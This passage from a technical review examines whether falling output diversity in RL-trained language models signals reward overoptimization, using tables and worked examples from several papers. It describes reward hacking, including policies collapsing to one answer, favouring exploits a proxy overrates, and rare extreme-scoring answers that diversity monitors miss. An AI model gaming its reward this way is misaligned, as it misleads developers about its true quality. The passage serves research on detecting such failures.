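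The proof also assumes that the policy's most likely answer always wins the vote. With 15 samples and two answers at 60% and 40%, the less likely answer wins 21% of the time, and training then pushes the policy toward it. With two answers and an odd number of samples, the average update still favors the more likely answer. A run with a small learning rate will therefore almost always converge on that answer, but a run with large steps may converge on the less likely one.

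Settling on the majority answer does not necessarily lower average accuracy. Suppose a policy faces ten problems with two possible answers each. It answers correctly 60% of the time on six of them and 30% of the time on the other four, so its average accuracy is 48%. After it fully converges on the majority answer to each problem, it always gets the six right and the four wrong, and its average accuracy rises to 60%.

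| | Correct, before | Correct, after | Entropy of answers, before | Entropy of answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six problems with a correct majority | 60% | 100% | 0.67 | 0 |
| Four problems with a wrong majority | 30% | 0% | 0.61 | 0 |

Training on the four problems is a clear case of overoptimization, since agreement rises while correctness falls. Training on the other six is healthy. Entropy falls to zero on all ten, so it doesn't distinguish the two kinds of problem.

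The proof also doesn't explain the worst failures of these rewards. It treats each problem separately, and if training worked that way, a fully converged policy would be as accurate as the original policy's majority vote. A real model uses the same parameters for every problem, so a habit learned on some problems can spread to the rest. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* gives the example of a policy that answers "0" to every mathematics problem, which always matches its own majority vote but is almost always wrong.

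The policy that always answers "0" and the policy that has settled on its majority answers have equally little diversity within each problem, but the second still gives different answers to different questions. To detect the collapse to "0", a monitor should count how often the same final answer recurs across unrelated problems.

### True labels narrow a policy too

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* also compares reliable and flawed labels. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with GRPO on true answers, with TTRL on majority votes, and with their own method, CoVo, which needs no labels. CoVo divides each solution into steps and checks which of the sampled final answers the model finds most likely after each step. A solution earns a high reward if its final answer is the most likely one after most steps and no other answer is the most likely late in the reasoning.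 CoVo adds a bonus for unlikely steps to keep solutions varied.

The results below are from the MATH benchmark of competition-style problems. Similarity is the average cosine similarity between text embeddings, and word overlap is Self-BLEU, which measures how many word sequences the solutions share. Higher values of both mean less diversity.

| Training | Accuracy | Token entropy | Similarity | Word overlap |
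|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 0.150 | 0.892 | 0.688 |
| True answers (GRPO) | 67.4% | 0.033 | 0.938 | 0.920 |
| Majority vote (TTRL) | 67.8% | 0.065 | 0.914 | 0.927 |
| CoVo | 68.2% | 0.082 | 0.911 | 0.789 |

The policy trained on true answers had the lowest entropy and the most similar solutions. Its entropy was about half that of the policy trained on majority votes, which was rewarded directly for agreement. The three trained policies differed in accuracy by at most four problems out of 500. An entropy alarm with a threshold of 0.05 would have stopped the run with reliable labels and let the run with flawed labels continue.

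These figures are good evidence that entropy can fall by nearly 80% without any loss of accuracy. They are weaker evidence of what happens once a reward fails. According to the paper, performance under the majority-vote reward collapses as training continues. The TTRL policy in the table is more accurate than the untrained model, so it presumably comes from before the collapse, and the table includes no measurement of diversity after it.

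The measures also disagreed on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Training on true answers cut token entropy from 0.739 to 0.384 and raised word overlap, which both indicate less diverse solutions, but average embedding similarity fell from 0.852 to 0.801, which indicates more diverse ones.

### Training a policy to be certain

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, went a step further and rewarded the model's certainty directly. They used three rewards, none of which requires a known answer:

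- **Token-level entropy:** minus the average entropy of the next-token distributions along the solution.
- **Trajectory-level entropy:** the log-probability of the solution divided by its length.
- **Self-certainty:** the average KL divergence from a uniform distribution over the vocabulary to the next-token distribution.

Averaged over the policy's own solutions, the token-level reward is exactly minus the policy entropy, so any increase in this proxy reward is an equal decrease in the diversity measure. The other two rewards also push entropy down, because both are higher when the model puts more probability on the tokens it already favors. The researchers report that entropy fell steadily during training and that its trend closely matched that of the average reward.

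They trained on 7,500 mathematics problems, with 128 problems per step and eight solutions to each. Every 20 steps they measured accuracy against known answers. Their results on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, include very different outcomes:

| Model and reward | Step 0 | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, self-certainty | 52.4% | 58.3% | 52.6% | 49.6% | 45.4% |
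| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, self-certainty | 63.6% | 62.1% | 59.1% | 53.4% | 49.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, self-certainty | 59.1% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 51.8% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, token-level entropy | 59.1% | 72.2% | 72.3% | 79.8% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math, self-certainty | 53.2% | 63.0% | 64.6% | 65.6% | 67.0% |

The first row shows the classic overoptimization curve, in which the proxy keeps rising while accuracy first improves and then falls below its starting point. Entropy fell from the beginning, so in this run diversity did decline before accuracy did. But in the last row, a run with the same kind of reward, accuracy was still rising at step 80. An alarm based on falling entropy would go off in both runs, and its timing would be little help in predicting when accuracy peaks, which ranged from step 0 to step 80 or later across the table.

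The researchers trained the two Qwen2.5-3B models with an entropy reward in four runs, and all four broke down entirely by step 80. The paper describes very large gradients and a sudden drop in response length as warning signs of such breakdowns.

Whether a run counts as overoptimized can also depend on the test. The fourth run in the table raised accuracy on MATH500 from 59.1% to 78.8%, but its accuracy on AIME 2025, a much harder competition, rose from 50.0% to 61.5% at step 20 and then fell to 30.8%. The AIME scores are consistent with a set of only 26 problems, which would make the overall fall one from 13 correct answers to 8, and that could partly be noise. The contrast is still plausible because the researchers allowed 3,072 tokens per response on MATH500 and 20,480 on AIME. Shorter, more decisive reasoning would help a model finish within the first limit but could make it skip useful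 checking under the second.

An analysis of the Qwen2.5-3B run supports this explanation for the early gains. To count as correct on MATH500, a solution had to put its final answer in a box. The researchers counted right answers with and without the required format:

| | Step 0 | Step 20 | Step 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, right format | 260 | 288 | 261 |
| Right answer, wrong format | 31 | 1 | 0 |
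| All right answers | 291 | 289 | 261 |

The paper gives the last total as 235, but its counts add up to 261. Between steps 0 and 20, the policy learned to put answers in the required format but got no better at finding them. If the gold reward is accuracy in the required format, overoptimization began after about step 20. If it is mathematical correctness alone, quality never rose, and training raised only the proxy reward before correctness fell.

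One remainder problem illustrates both stages. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B found the correct answer, −13x + 3, but kept rechecking it until it ran out of tokens. After 40 training steps with the token-level reward, it gave the correct answer and stopped. After 80 steps, it added the terms incorrectly and gave −5x + 3 without checking.

*No Free Lunch* explains this pattern as a shift from too little confidence to too much. Its evidence is a count of words such as "but", "wait" and "alternatively", which tend to appear where the model is uncertain and reconsiders. With the self-certainty reward, these words fell from 5.4% to 3.4% of the text over 80 steps in Qwen3-1.7B. In Qwen3-4B, however, their share settled at 4.4% by step 20, and accuracy on MATH500 fell by almost five more points over the next 20 steps. Less reconsidering may be part of the explanation, but it can't account for that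 later fall.

Experiments with rewards for agreement and certainty show that narrowing and overoptimization can happen together. They are weak evidence about ordinary reward models, because these rewards directly favor narrower output. A reward model that overrates long or flattering answers doesn't measure how similar the answers are, so a link between narrowing and overoptimization would need separate evidence in that case.

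### Changing diversity on purpose

If a loss of diversity causes the loss of quality, reducing a policy's diversity should lower its quality, and preserving diversity should prevent the decline. If the loss of diversity is only a side effect of strong optimization, changing diversity alone should have little effect on quality.

Rewarding a model for certainty is an experiment of the first kind, since it reduces entropy without an outside judge. Accuracy rose substantially at first in several runs, and it kept rising throughout in the mathematics model. Lower entropy therefore does not by itself reduce quality, at least over 80 steps and on tasks with one correct answer.

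*No Free Lunch* also varied the model's starting entropy by blending the parameters of the Qwen2.5-3B base model with those of its instruction-tuned version in different proportions. It then trained each blend with the self-certainty reward. Blends with a starting entropy of 0.489 or more improved clearly, while a blend at 0.436 and the instruction-tuned model at 0.377 barely improved or got worse. The paper concludes that starting entropy is a key factor in whether the method works.

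Blending changes much more than entropy, though. Blends closer to the instruction-tuned model probably follow the required format better from the start, and better formatting produced most of the early gain in Qwen2.5-3B. The low-entropy models may therefore have had less left to learn from this reward. To separate the two explanations, one could first train the base model to use the answer box, changing its entropy as little as possible, and then test whether the self-certainty reward still helps it.

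Other researchers use reinforcement learning to increase diversity and quality together, as in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) and *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026). CoVo's bonus is a simple example. For each step of a solution, it takes minus the average log-probability of the tokens, so unlikely steps earn more, and subtracts a penalty meant to keep a few very improbable tokens from dominating. The main part of the bonus is the trajectory-level certainty reward with its sign reversed. The pseudocode in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* omits the minus sign, which would make the bonus favor likely steps, so the results are evidence about diversity only if the experiments followed the formula.

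The paper reports accuracy for CoVo with the bonus, without it, and with the bonus as the only reward:

| Model and benchmark | Untrained | With bonus | Without bonus | Bonus only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, MATH500 | 63.6% | 68.2% | 68.0% | 61.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, GSM8K | 85.9% | 88.7% | 88.4% | 80.6% |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH500 | 47.0% | 51.2% | 51.6% | 46.2% |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, GSM8K | 75.8% | 79.6% | 79.5% | 69.5% |

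GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems. Adding the bonus changed accuracy by less than half a point in each of these cases. The bonus helped the Qwen model on all seven benchmarks, usually by less than a point, and the Llama model on four. Rewarding unlikely steps alone made both models worse than before training.

The small effect is weak evidence against the idea that narrowing lowers quality, because the runs without the bonus had not lost accuracy and extra diversity had no decline to prevent. The paper doesn't report how diverse solutions were without the bonus, so CoVo's greater diversity compared with TTRL could come from its different main reward.

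The modified reward of GX-Chen and colleagues, which was designed to preserve diversity, had a larger effect on quality. In their chat experiment, it raised the score from the second, held-out reward model well above the level under ordinary GRPO, but semantic diversity was no higher. The improvement in quality must therefore have come from something other than greater semantic diversity.

### Why an improvement is hard to interpret

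Suppose that a diversity bonus raises both diversity and the gold reward. It still doesn't follow that lost diversity had caused the problem, because the bonus also weakens the pull of the proxy. Let β be the size of an entropy bonus. The objective becomes the average of r̂ − τ · KL + β · entropy, and its exact solution is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(τ/(τ + β)) · exp(r̂(y) / (τ + β))

The bonus reduces the optimization strength from 1/τ to 1/(τ + β), as a higher KL penalty would. It also raises the reference probabilities to a power below one, which makes rare answers more common.

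The earlier example with an ordinary output, a good one and a rare exploiting one that the proxy overrates shows how misleading the result can be. Starting from a run with τ = 0.333, we can add an entropy bonus of 0.292, or raise τ by the same amount:

| Setting | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Entropy | Share of exploiting output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.333, no bonus | 2.05 | −0.14 | 0.84 | 55% |
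| τ = 0.333, bonus of 0.292 | 1.81 | −0.07 | 0.98 | 47% |
| τ = 0.625, no bonus | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 5% |

The first two rows show that the bonus increased diversity and reduced reward hacking. The third row shows that greater diversity did not cause the improvement, since raising the KL penalty gives by far the highest gold reward and the lowest entropy of the three. The bonus raised gold reward slightly by weakening the proxy's influence, but making the rare exploit more common offset most of that gain.

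If the exploit were a common answer and the good answers were rare, a bonus that made rare answers more common would help. Its effect depends on which answers the proxy overrates, so success with one reward model is little reason to expect success with another.

A diversity bonus also changes which answers the policy tries during training. A policy that keeps sampling unusual answers may find better ones it would otherwise have missed, which may raise its gold reward. It may also find exploits in the reward model sooner. In both cases, diversity affects quality by changing which answers the policy finds, which is different from narrow outputs being worse in themselves.

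A fairer experiment would add a control run with a higher KL penalty or fewer steps, set to reach the same proxy reward as the run with the bonus. If the run with the bonus still has a higher gold reward, weaker optimization cannot explain the difference. To remove the effect of exploration as well, researchers could keep the policy fixed and lower the sampling temperature, which makes outputs narrower without further reward training. If the gold reward stays the same, narrowness itself probably does not lower it, although a very low temperature can also cause repetition.

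The experiments differ mainly in whether they followed quality and diversity over time:

| Study | Proxy | Measure of true quality | Measure of diversity | Result | Order in time shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues, RLHF | Reward model | GPT-4 preferences | Word and embedding measures, among others | Better on new inputs, less diverse | No, finished policies only |
| GX-Chen and colleagues, GRPO on chat | Reward model | Second reward model | Word and embedding measures | Quality up, semantic diversity down | No |
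| *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, GRPO | True answers | Accuracy | Token entropy, embeddings, word overlap | Accuracy up, largest fall in entropy | No |
| *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, TTRL | Majority vote | Accuracy | Token entropy, embeddings, word overlap | Accuracy up, smaller fall in entropy, later collapse | No diversity reported after the collapse |
| *No Free Lunch* | The model's own certainty | Accuracy | Token entropy | Entropy down, accuracy peaks at different steps or keeps rising | Yes, but the proxy itself rewards low entropy |

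## Narrowing without overoptimization

The main objection to using diversity loss as a sign of overoptimization is that outputs become less diverse in almost every kind of post-training, including kinds that have no reward to exploit. If healthy runs lose as much diversity as failing ones, a monitor that checks for diversity loss will flag most failing runs but also almost all healthy ones. The strength of this objection depends on which outputs disappear and what the monitor compares the run's outputs with.

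### Supervised training narrows too

Karouzos and colleagues traced diversity through the post-training of Olmo 3, a family of language models whose developers published checkpoints from every stage. They compared 13 checkpoints of 7 billion parameters on 15 tasks, with four measures of diversity. Two lines of models, called Think and Instruct, went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Six RL-Zero models skipped the first two stages and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows how each stage changed mean embedding distance, as a percentage of the base model's value:

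| Line | Supervised | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning has no reward score for the policy to exploit, so the 62% loss of diversity in the Think line cannot be reward overoptimization. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the loss to the training data. Think learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by only two other models, while the Instruct examples came from a wider range of sources.

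The two supervised figures are not directly comparable, because Instruct's supervised stage started from the Think model, whose outputs had already narrowed. Instruct's supervised examples raised diversity from 38% of the base level to 62%. Supervised data can therefore greatly raise or lower diversity without any reward.

The narrower models were also much better by most measures. On creative writing, mean distance fell from 0.54 to about 0.20 in both lines, and the Vendi score fell from 6.9 to 2.6, but a judge model, GPT-4.1 mini, preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. In the Think line, a word-based monitor would have recorded an increase in diversity on the same task, where lexical diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, lexical diversity fell from 0.45 to 0.32.

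The RL-Zero models retained 93% of their diversity on average, but this is weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves diversity, because the models had not improved much. They solved between 50% and 61% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. The average also combines large changes in both directions. In the RL-Zero model rewarded for following instructions, mean distance fell from 0.319 to 0.176 on one set of open-ended requests and rose from 0.239 to 0.491 on a test of code reasoning.

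These results rule out any fixed level of diversity as a threshold, since a model can be far below it before reward training begins. They are a weaker objection to tracking the change in diversity from the start of reward training. Over that period, diversity rose slightly in the Think line and fell by about 13% in the Instruct line, from 39% of the base level to 34%. On GSM8K, the fall in the Instruct line was much steeper, from 0.141 to 0.078. Whether such a fall is a loss depends on which outputs disappeared.

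### When the missing outputs were wrong

Some of the variety in a base model's outputs comes from its mistakes. Sixteen attempts at a problem may include several different wrong answers, and a policy that learns to solve the problem stops giving them. Karouzos and colleagues separate this effect from narrowing among correct outputs by computing mean embedding distance on all outputs for a prompt (Dₐ) and on only the correct ones (D꜀). The fall in D꜀ divided by the fall in Dₐ gives the share of the loss that persists among correct outputs.

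Suppose a policy writes eight outputs for a prompt, four correct and four wrong. Two correct outputs are 0.2 apart, and any pair that includes a wrong output is 0.4 apart. Of the 28 pairs, 6 contain only correct outputs, so Dₐ is (6 · 0.2 + 22 · 0.4) / 28, or 0.357. Training then makes all eight outputs correct, and the correct outputs either keep their variety or lose half of it:

| | Correct | Dₐ | D꜀ | Share persisting |
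|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4 of 8 | 0.357 | 0.20 | – |
| After, variety kept | 8 of 8 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0% |
| After, variety halved | 8 of 8 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 39% |

In the middle row, a monitor that tracks only Dₐ records a 44% loss of diversity, although the policy has only stopped making errors.

The share of the diversity loss that persisted among correct outputs varied widely between tasks. It was less than 10% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems; 38% on MBPP, another programming set; 57–64% on mathematics; and 83.4% on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys checkable instructions about format. An alarm based on embedding distance would therefore have gone off on HumanEval mainly because the policy had become more accurate, while on IFEval it would have detected real narrowing. But IFEval counts an output as correct if it satisfies the constraints, regardless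 of the quality of its content, so the figure doesn't show whether the surviving outputs were better than the lost ones.

These shares are uncertain for two reasons. First, D꜀ is defined only for prompts with at least two correct outputs, and the trained models solve prompts that the base model rarely does. Unless both averages cover the same prompts, part of the change in D꜀ reflects a change in the problems. Second, the amount of narrowing may depend on how diversity is measured. Karouzos and colleagues also compared the structure of programs, and they contrast an average distance of 0.53 for Think's correct HumanEval programs with 0.89 for the base and RL-Zero models. That gap suggests more narrowing than the embeddings do, but the 0.89 comes from a different benchmark, MBPP.

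Narrowing among correct outputs does have drawbacks. Majority voting, for example, helps only if the sampled solutions do not all repeat the same mistake. On a set of algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and Think with its reasoning switched off were both about 49% accurate. The RL-Zero model's correct outputs were twice as diverse, and voting over 16 samples raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think. Because the two models started at similar accuracy, this is better evidence than the headline contrast on GSM8K, where voting added 24 points to the base model and 0.4 to Think. Think was already at 93% on GSM8K and had little room to improve.

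The effect can reverse the ranking of two models. Think solved 87.7% of HumanEval problems on the first attempt, compared with 81.2% for Instruct. Given 16 attempts, Instruct solved 98.2% and Think 95.7%. If developers care only about the first attempt, Think's lower score at 16 attempts does not reduce the gold reward.

### Is lost entropy the price of accuracy?

The strongest support for the objection comes from experiments with verifiable rewards, where accuracy on held-out problems can serve as the gold reward. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, tasks they chose partly to avoid reward hacking. The training objective included nothing to preserve policy entropy, which dropped sharply at the start of every run and kept falling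 toward zero. Held-out accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off. The first 200 of 2,400 steps accounted for 73% of the lost entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy.

One formula fitted the relation in all the runs:

R = −a · exp(H) + b

In the equation R = −a·exp(H) + b, R is held-out accuracy, H is average token entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and dataset. With made-up values of a = 0.1 and b = 0.6, accuracy is 32.8% at an entropy of 1 nat, 43.5% at 0.5 nats and 50% at zero. Accuracy therefore rises 10.7 points as entropy falls by the first half nat and 6.5 points as it falls by the second, and it can't rise further once entropy reaches zero. For the Qwen2.5 models, a fit to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with an average error of about one point.

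Cui and colleagues conclude that the policy trades entropy for performance. An alarm for falling entropy would therefore have gone off in all 11 healthy runs. If these runs were an independent sample of healthy training, we could be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is above 76%. If half of all runs overoptimize and the alarm catches every one of them, then at a false-alarm rate of 76%, an alarm would raise the probability of overoptimization only from 50% to 57%. The 11 models come from four families, so they are not really independent, but the false-alarm rate is clearly high.

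The claim that accuracy can rise only if entropy falls is much weaker. Two quantities that both change fast and then level off will fit a smooth two-parameter curve even if neither affects the other. A better test is to keep entropy high and see whether accuracy still rises.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* reports an attempt to maintain entropy while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics. The researchers measured the model's entropy on 1,000 prompts before training and used that value as a target. Whenever entropy was below the target, they added an entropy bonus to the objective and increased it at each step until entropy recovered. Entropy first fell sharply, then rose and fluctuated around its starting value. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, kept rising and overtook that of an ordinary run whose entropy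 had collapsed. In this one model, then, the gains did not require a lasting loss of entropy.

Cui and colleagues' formula covers runs without intervention, but they also developed two methods that limit updates on the tokens most responsible for the fall in entropy. According to verl's *Recipe*, a documentation page for the training software they used, these methods raised average accuracy over ordinary GRPO by 2.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and by 6.4 points for a 32-billion-parameter one. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have observed different entropy patterns with other models and data, so the formula may not hold universally.

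Other experiments disagree about which direction of entropy is healthy:

- In *Learning on the Job* (2025), Qwen3-8B did poorly on programming problems while its entropy fell, and did far better under a setting that made entropy rise.
- *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reports worse mathematical reasoning both when entropy collapsed and when it grew very large.
- *What Broke & Why* describes low-entropy runs in which the policy was sharpening productively, and a run in which entropy stayed up while accuracy zigzagged.

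Even within a single training setup, the relation between entropy and accuracy depends on the test. *Revisiting Entropy* reports rank correlations between the two, where +1 means that they always rise and fall together. After training on mathematics alone, the correlation was −0.89 on a programming benchmark, +0.63 on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, and between −0.15 and +0.42 on five mathematics benchmarks. Lower entropy therefore went with better programming and worse instruction-following, and a team could not have told from entropy alone which of these it was seeing.

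### Entropy under a meaningless reward

A reward can also carry no information. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems and assigned rewards of 1 or 0 with equal probability, regardless of the answer. The average proxy reward is then one half for every policy, so training cannot raise it and overoptimization in the usual sense is impossible.

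Entropy still fell steadily when the researchers used clipping, a standard safeguard in GRPO, but rose when they removed it. Clipping limits how much a single update can change a token's probability, in this case to an increase of at most 20%. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches that limit at 0.012, but a token at 0.9 can never reach it because its probability would have to exceed one. Clipping therefore blocks chance increases mainly for rare tokens, which concentrates probability on the common ones.

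The covariance formula for entropy change doesn't capture this effect, because coin flips are uncorrelated with how likely an answer is and the formula therefore predicts no change on average. Chen, Li and colleagues derive a more precise result for training without clipping. For a policy that chooses between two options, random updates lower entropy on average when the likelier option has a probability below about 0.82, and raise it above that. This is because any change from 50/50 makes the choice less even, while a 90/10 split has much more room to become even than to become more lopsided.

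*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that, when rewards are real, the clipping limit on decreases in probability raises entropy and the limit on increases lowers it. Each result is an average over three runs. Someone monitoring training could therefore see entropy fall in one run and rise in another because of a single training setting, even with the same reward in both.

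Accuracy under coin-flip rewards did not follow entropy consistently. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy on MATH500 often improved without clipping, as entropy rose, and could decline with clipping, as entropy fell. This result supports treating falling entropy as a sign of trouble, but a distilled Llama model also improved with clipping. Without clipping, that model went from 65.6% to 76.6% accuracy in 100 steps, then collapsed around step 150 when its gradients exploded. On harder problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy drifted like a random walk.

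It is still unclear why a meaningless reward would ever improve accuracy. Chen, Li and colleagues propose that strong models lose less from random mislabelling because most of their answers are correct. Their own formulas show that this cannot be the whole explanation. If 12 of 16 answers are correct, accurate rewards would give the correct ones a total advantage of 12 · 4/16 = 3 (before the usual division by the standard deviation), and the expected loss from random rewards is also 3. The net push toward correct answers is therefore zero, as it is for any number of correct answers. Chen, Li and colleagues also cite Oertell and colleagues, who found no consistent improvement.

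Under GRPO, a constant reward makes every advantage zero and has no effect on the policy, so it cannot serve as a simpler test.

Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained directly for lower entropy and saw substantial gains in reasoning without any check of correctness, according to Chen, Li and colleagues, who suggest that the outcome depends on the starting policy. A strong model on easy problems already puts most of its probability on correct solutions, so concentrating it further helps. On hard problems, most of the probability may be on wrong solutions, and lowering entropy then reinforces them, as training on majority votes does. One run by Chen, Li and colleagues on noisier and harder data ended with low entropy and a worse policy. The certainty rewards in *No Free Lunch* had equally mixed results.

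### Narrowing after the gains have stopped

Someone who still wants to use diversity can reply that these cases only rule out treating every drop in diversity as a warning. Narrowing might be informative if it continues after improvement has stopped, if its rate changes suddenly, or if it occurs among good outputs.

The best support for the first of these comes from Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) *via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems, sampling eight solutions to each. They measured Pass@1, the share of problems solved in one attempt, and Pass@256, the share solved at least once in 256 attempts. A policy that solves a problem with probability p in one attempt has a 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ chance of solving it within k attempts.

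During the first five passes, success on the training problems and accuracy on held-out ones rose together. From then on, training success went from 68.7% to 77.1% while held-out accuracy stayed near 72%. On two harder benchmarks, the average results after pass 5 and pass 20 were:

| | Pass 5 | Pass 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in one attempt | 37.3% | 37.7% |
| Solved in 256 attempts | 75.2% | 70.6% |

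The last 15 passes therefore raised single-attempt success (Pass@1) by 0.4 points and lowered success within 256 attempts (Pass@256) by 4.6 points. Whether this is overoptimization depends on which measure is the gold reward. If it is Pass@256, this is clearly overoptimization, since training success rose while the gold reward fell. If it is Pass@1, the gold reward stalled, which counts as overoptimization only under the broader definition.

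Pass@256 can fall while Pass@1 rises because Pass@256 depends almost entirely on problems the policy rarely solves. Suppose a policy solves one problem 70% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these figures to 74% and 0.1%. Average Pass@1 rises from 36% to 37%, but the chance of solving the second problem within 256 attempts falls from 99.4% to 22.6%. The policy has mostly lost its rare correct answers to the hard problem, rather than redundant ways to solve the easy one.

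Chen, Zheng and colleagues argue that most updates in standard training cannot improve Pass@256. If one of eight sampled solutions is correct, the probability p that a single sample is correct is about 1/8. The chance of failing 256 times in a row is then around 10⁻¹⁵, so Pass@256 is already close to 100%. They extend this to any problem likely enough to produce a success in eight tries, which is too broad. A problem with p = 0.001 will occasionally produce a success, but its Pass@256 is only 22.6%. The main argument still holds because most problems with a success are far easier than that.

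In an intervention experiment, training only on problems with no success among eight samples raised Pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks. Training on problems with more successes lowered it, and the decline grew with the success rate. The loss therefore comes largely from continued training on problems the policy can already solve.

This is good evidence that narrowing after a plateau can mark a real loss, but measuring diversity doesn't replace measuring quality. The researchers knew from held-out accuracy that the gains had stopped, and a team with that measurement could stop at pass 5 without looking at diversity. They also used Pass@256 itself as their indicator of narrowing, so that indicator can't provide independent warning of a fall in Pass@256. Such a measure does add information about uses of the model that single-attempt accuracy leaves out.

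A sudden change in the rate of narrowing would be a more useful sign, because a team could detect it without any gold reward. In Cui and colleagues' runs, entropy loss and accuracy gains slowed together, and about 94% of the entropy loss and 93% of the accuracy gain had occurred after a third of training. A second steep drop in entropy after such a slowdown would be unusual. But training settings also change the rate. *Revisiting Entropy* found that making more updates on each batch of samples made entropy fall faster under default clipping and rise faster when the upper clipping limit was higher. The extra updates improved training reward but barely improved held-out accuracy, so training reward and true performance diverged whether entropy was falling or rising. None of these experiments tested whether the rate changes when a reward model starts to fail.

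Narrowing among good outputs is harder to monitor on the tasks where it would matter most. To compute D꜀, a team must know which outputs are correct. This is easy to check in mathematics and programming, where the team can also reward correctness directly. It is hard to judge for advice or stories, where the team relies on a reward model. The team could use a separate judge model to select the good outputs, but a judge that shares the reward model's errors would select outputs that exploit them.

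As a policy loses entropy, its confidence does seem to become less informative about whether its answers are correct. In a well-calibrated model, correct answers get higher probabilities than wrong ones. *Revisiting Entropy* found that GRPO training raised the probabilities of both and narrowed the gap between them. The effect was strongest in a run that rewarded low entropy and weakest in the run with the largest entropy bonus. A policy with collapsed entropy may therefore give equally high probabilities to right and wrong answers, which matters to anyone who uses those probabilities to decide when to check its answers. Its accuracy can still be higher than before training.

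## Overoptimization that leaves diversity intact

Diversity monitors raise many false alarms on healthy runs, and they also miss some damaged runs, because a run can go wrong without losing diversity. A policy can gain proxy reward by producing a few extreme answers, or by adding a feature to otherwise varied ones. In some image models, the usual entropy measure cannot change, and in some agent training, entropy rises while performance falls.

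### A few answers with enormous scores

Suppose that an answer's proxy reward is its gold reward plus an error. How much a policy can gain from the error depends on how common very large values are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, which means that

e^(tx) · P(value > x) → ∞ for every t > 0

Otherwise it is light-tailed. Normal and exponential distributions have light tails, while lognormal distributions and power laws have heavy ones.

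Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty offers little protection against heavy-tailed errors. If the reference policy's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target M and any limit on KL divergence, however small, some policy within that limit has an average proxy reward above M. If the gold reward is light-tailed, any gain in its average over the reference policy vanishes as the KL divergence approaches zero. "Catastrophic" here means only that optimization has gained nothing, and "Goodhart" refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

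The proof assigns a small total probability, c/x, to the answers that score above x. This raises the average proxy reward by at least about c and produces a KL divergence of roughly (c/x) · log(1/P(score > x)). With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than x, so the KL divergence shrinks to zero as x increases.

For example, suppose the reference policy gives an exploiting answer with probability e^(−100), the proxy scores it at 1,000, and ordinary answers average about zero. A new policy gives this answer 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. Its average proxy reward is higher by about 10, and its KL divergence is

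0.01 · log(0.01 / e^(−100)) + 0.99 · log 0.99 ≈ 0.94 nats

Suppose overoptimization makes a model give one fixed exploit answer 1% of the time and leaves its other answers unchanged. Whole-output entropy becomes 0.99 times its old value plus 0.06 nats, where the 0.06 is the uncertainty about whether the exploit will appear. If ordinary answers have 300 tokens at 0.7 nats each, entropy falls only from 210 to 208 nats. Mean embedding distance can even rise. If ordinary answers are 0.40 apart on average and the exploit is at distance 1 from all of them, the mean rises from 0.40 to 0.41.

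More extreme exploits make the change even harder to see. In the table below, the probability of an exploit with score x is e^(−√(10x)), a heavy tail. The average proxy reward rises by about 10 in every row.

| Exploit's score | Reference probability | Share of new policy's answers | KL divergence | Entropy (was 210) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | e^(−100) | 1% | 0.94 | 207.96 |
| 100,000 | e^(−1,000) | 0.01% | 0.10 | 209.98 |
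| 10,000,000 | e^(−10,000) | 0.0001% | 0.01 | 210.00 |

If proxy rewards instead followed an exponential distribution with mean 1, which has a light tail, raising the mean proxy reward by 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 7.6 nats.

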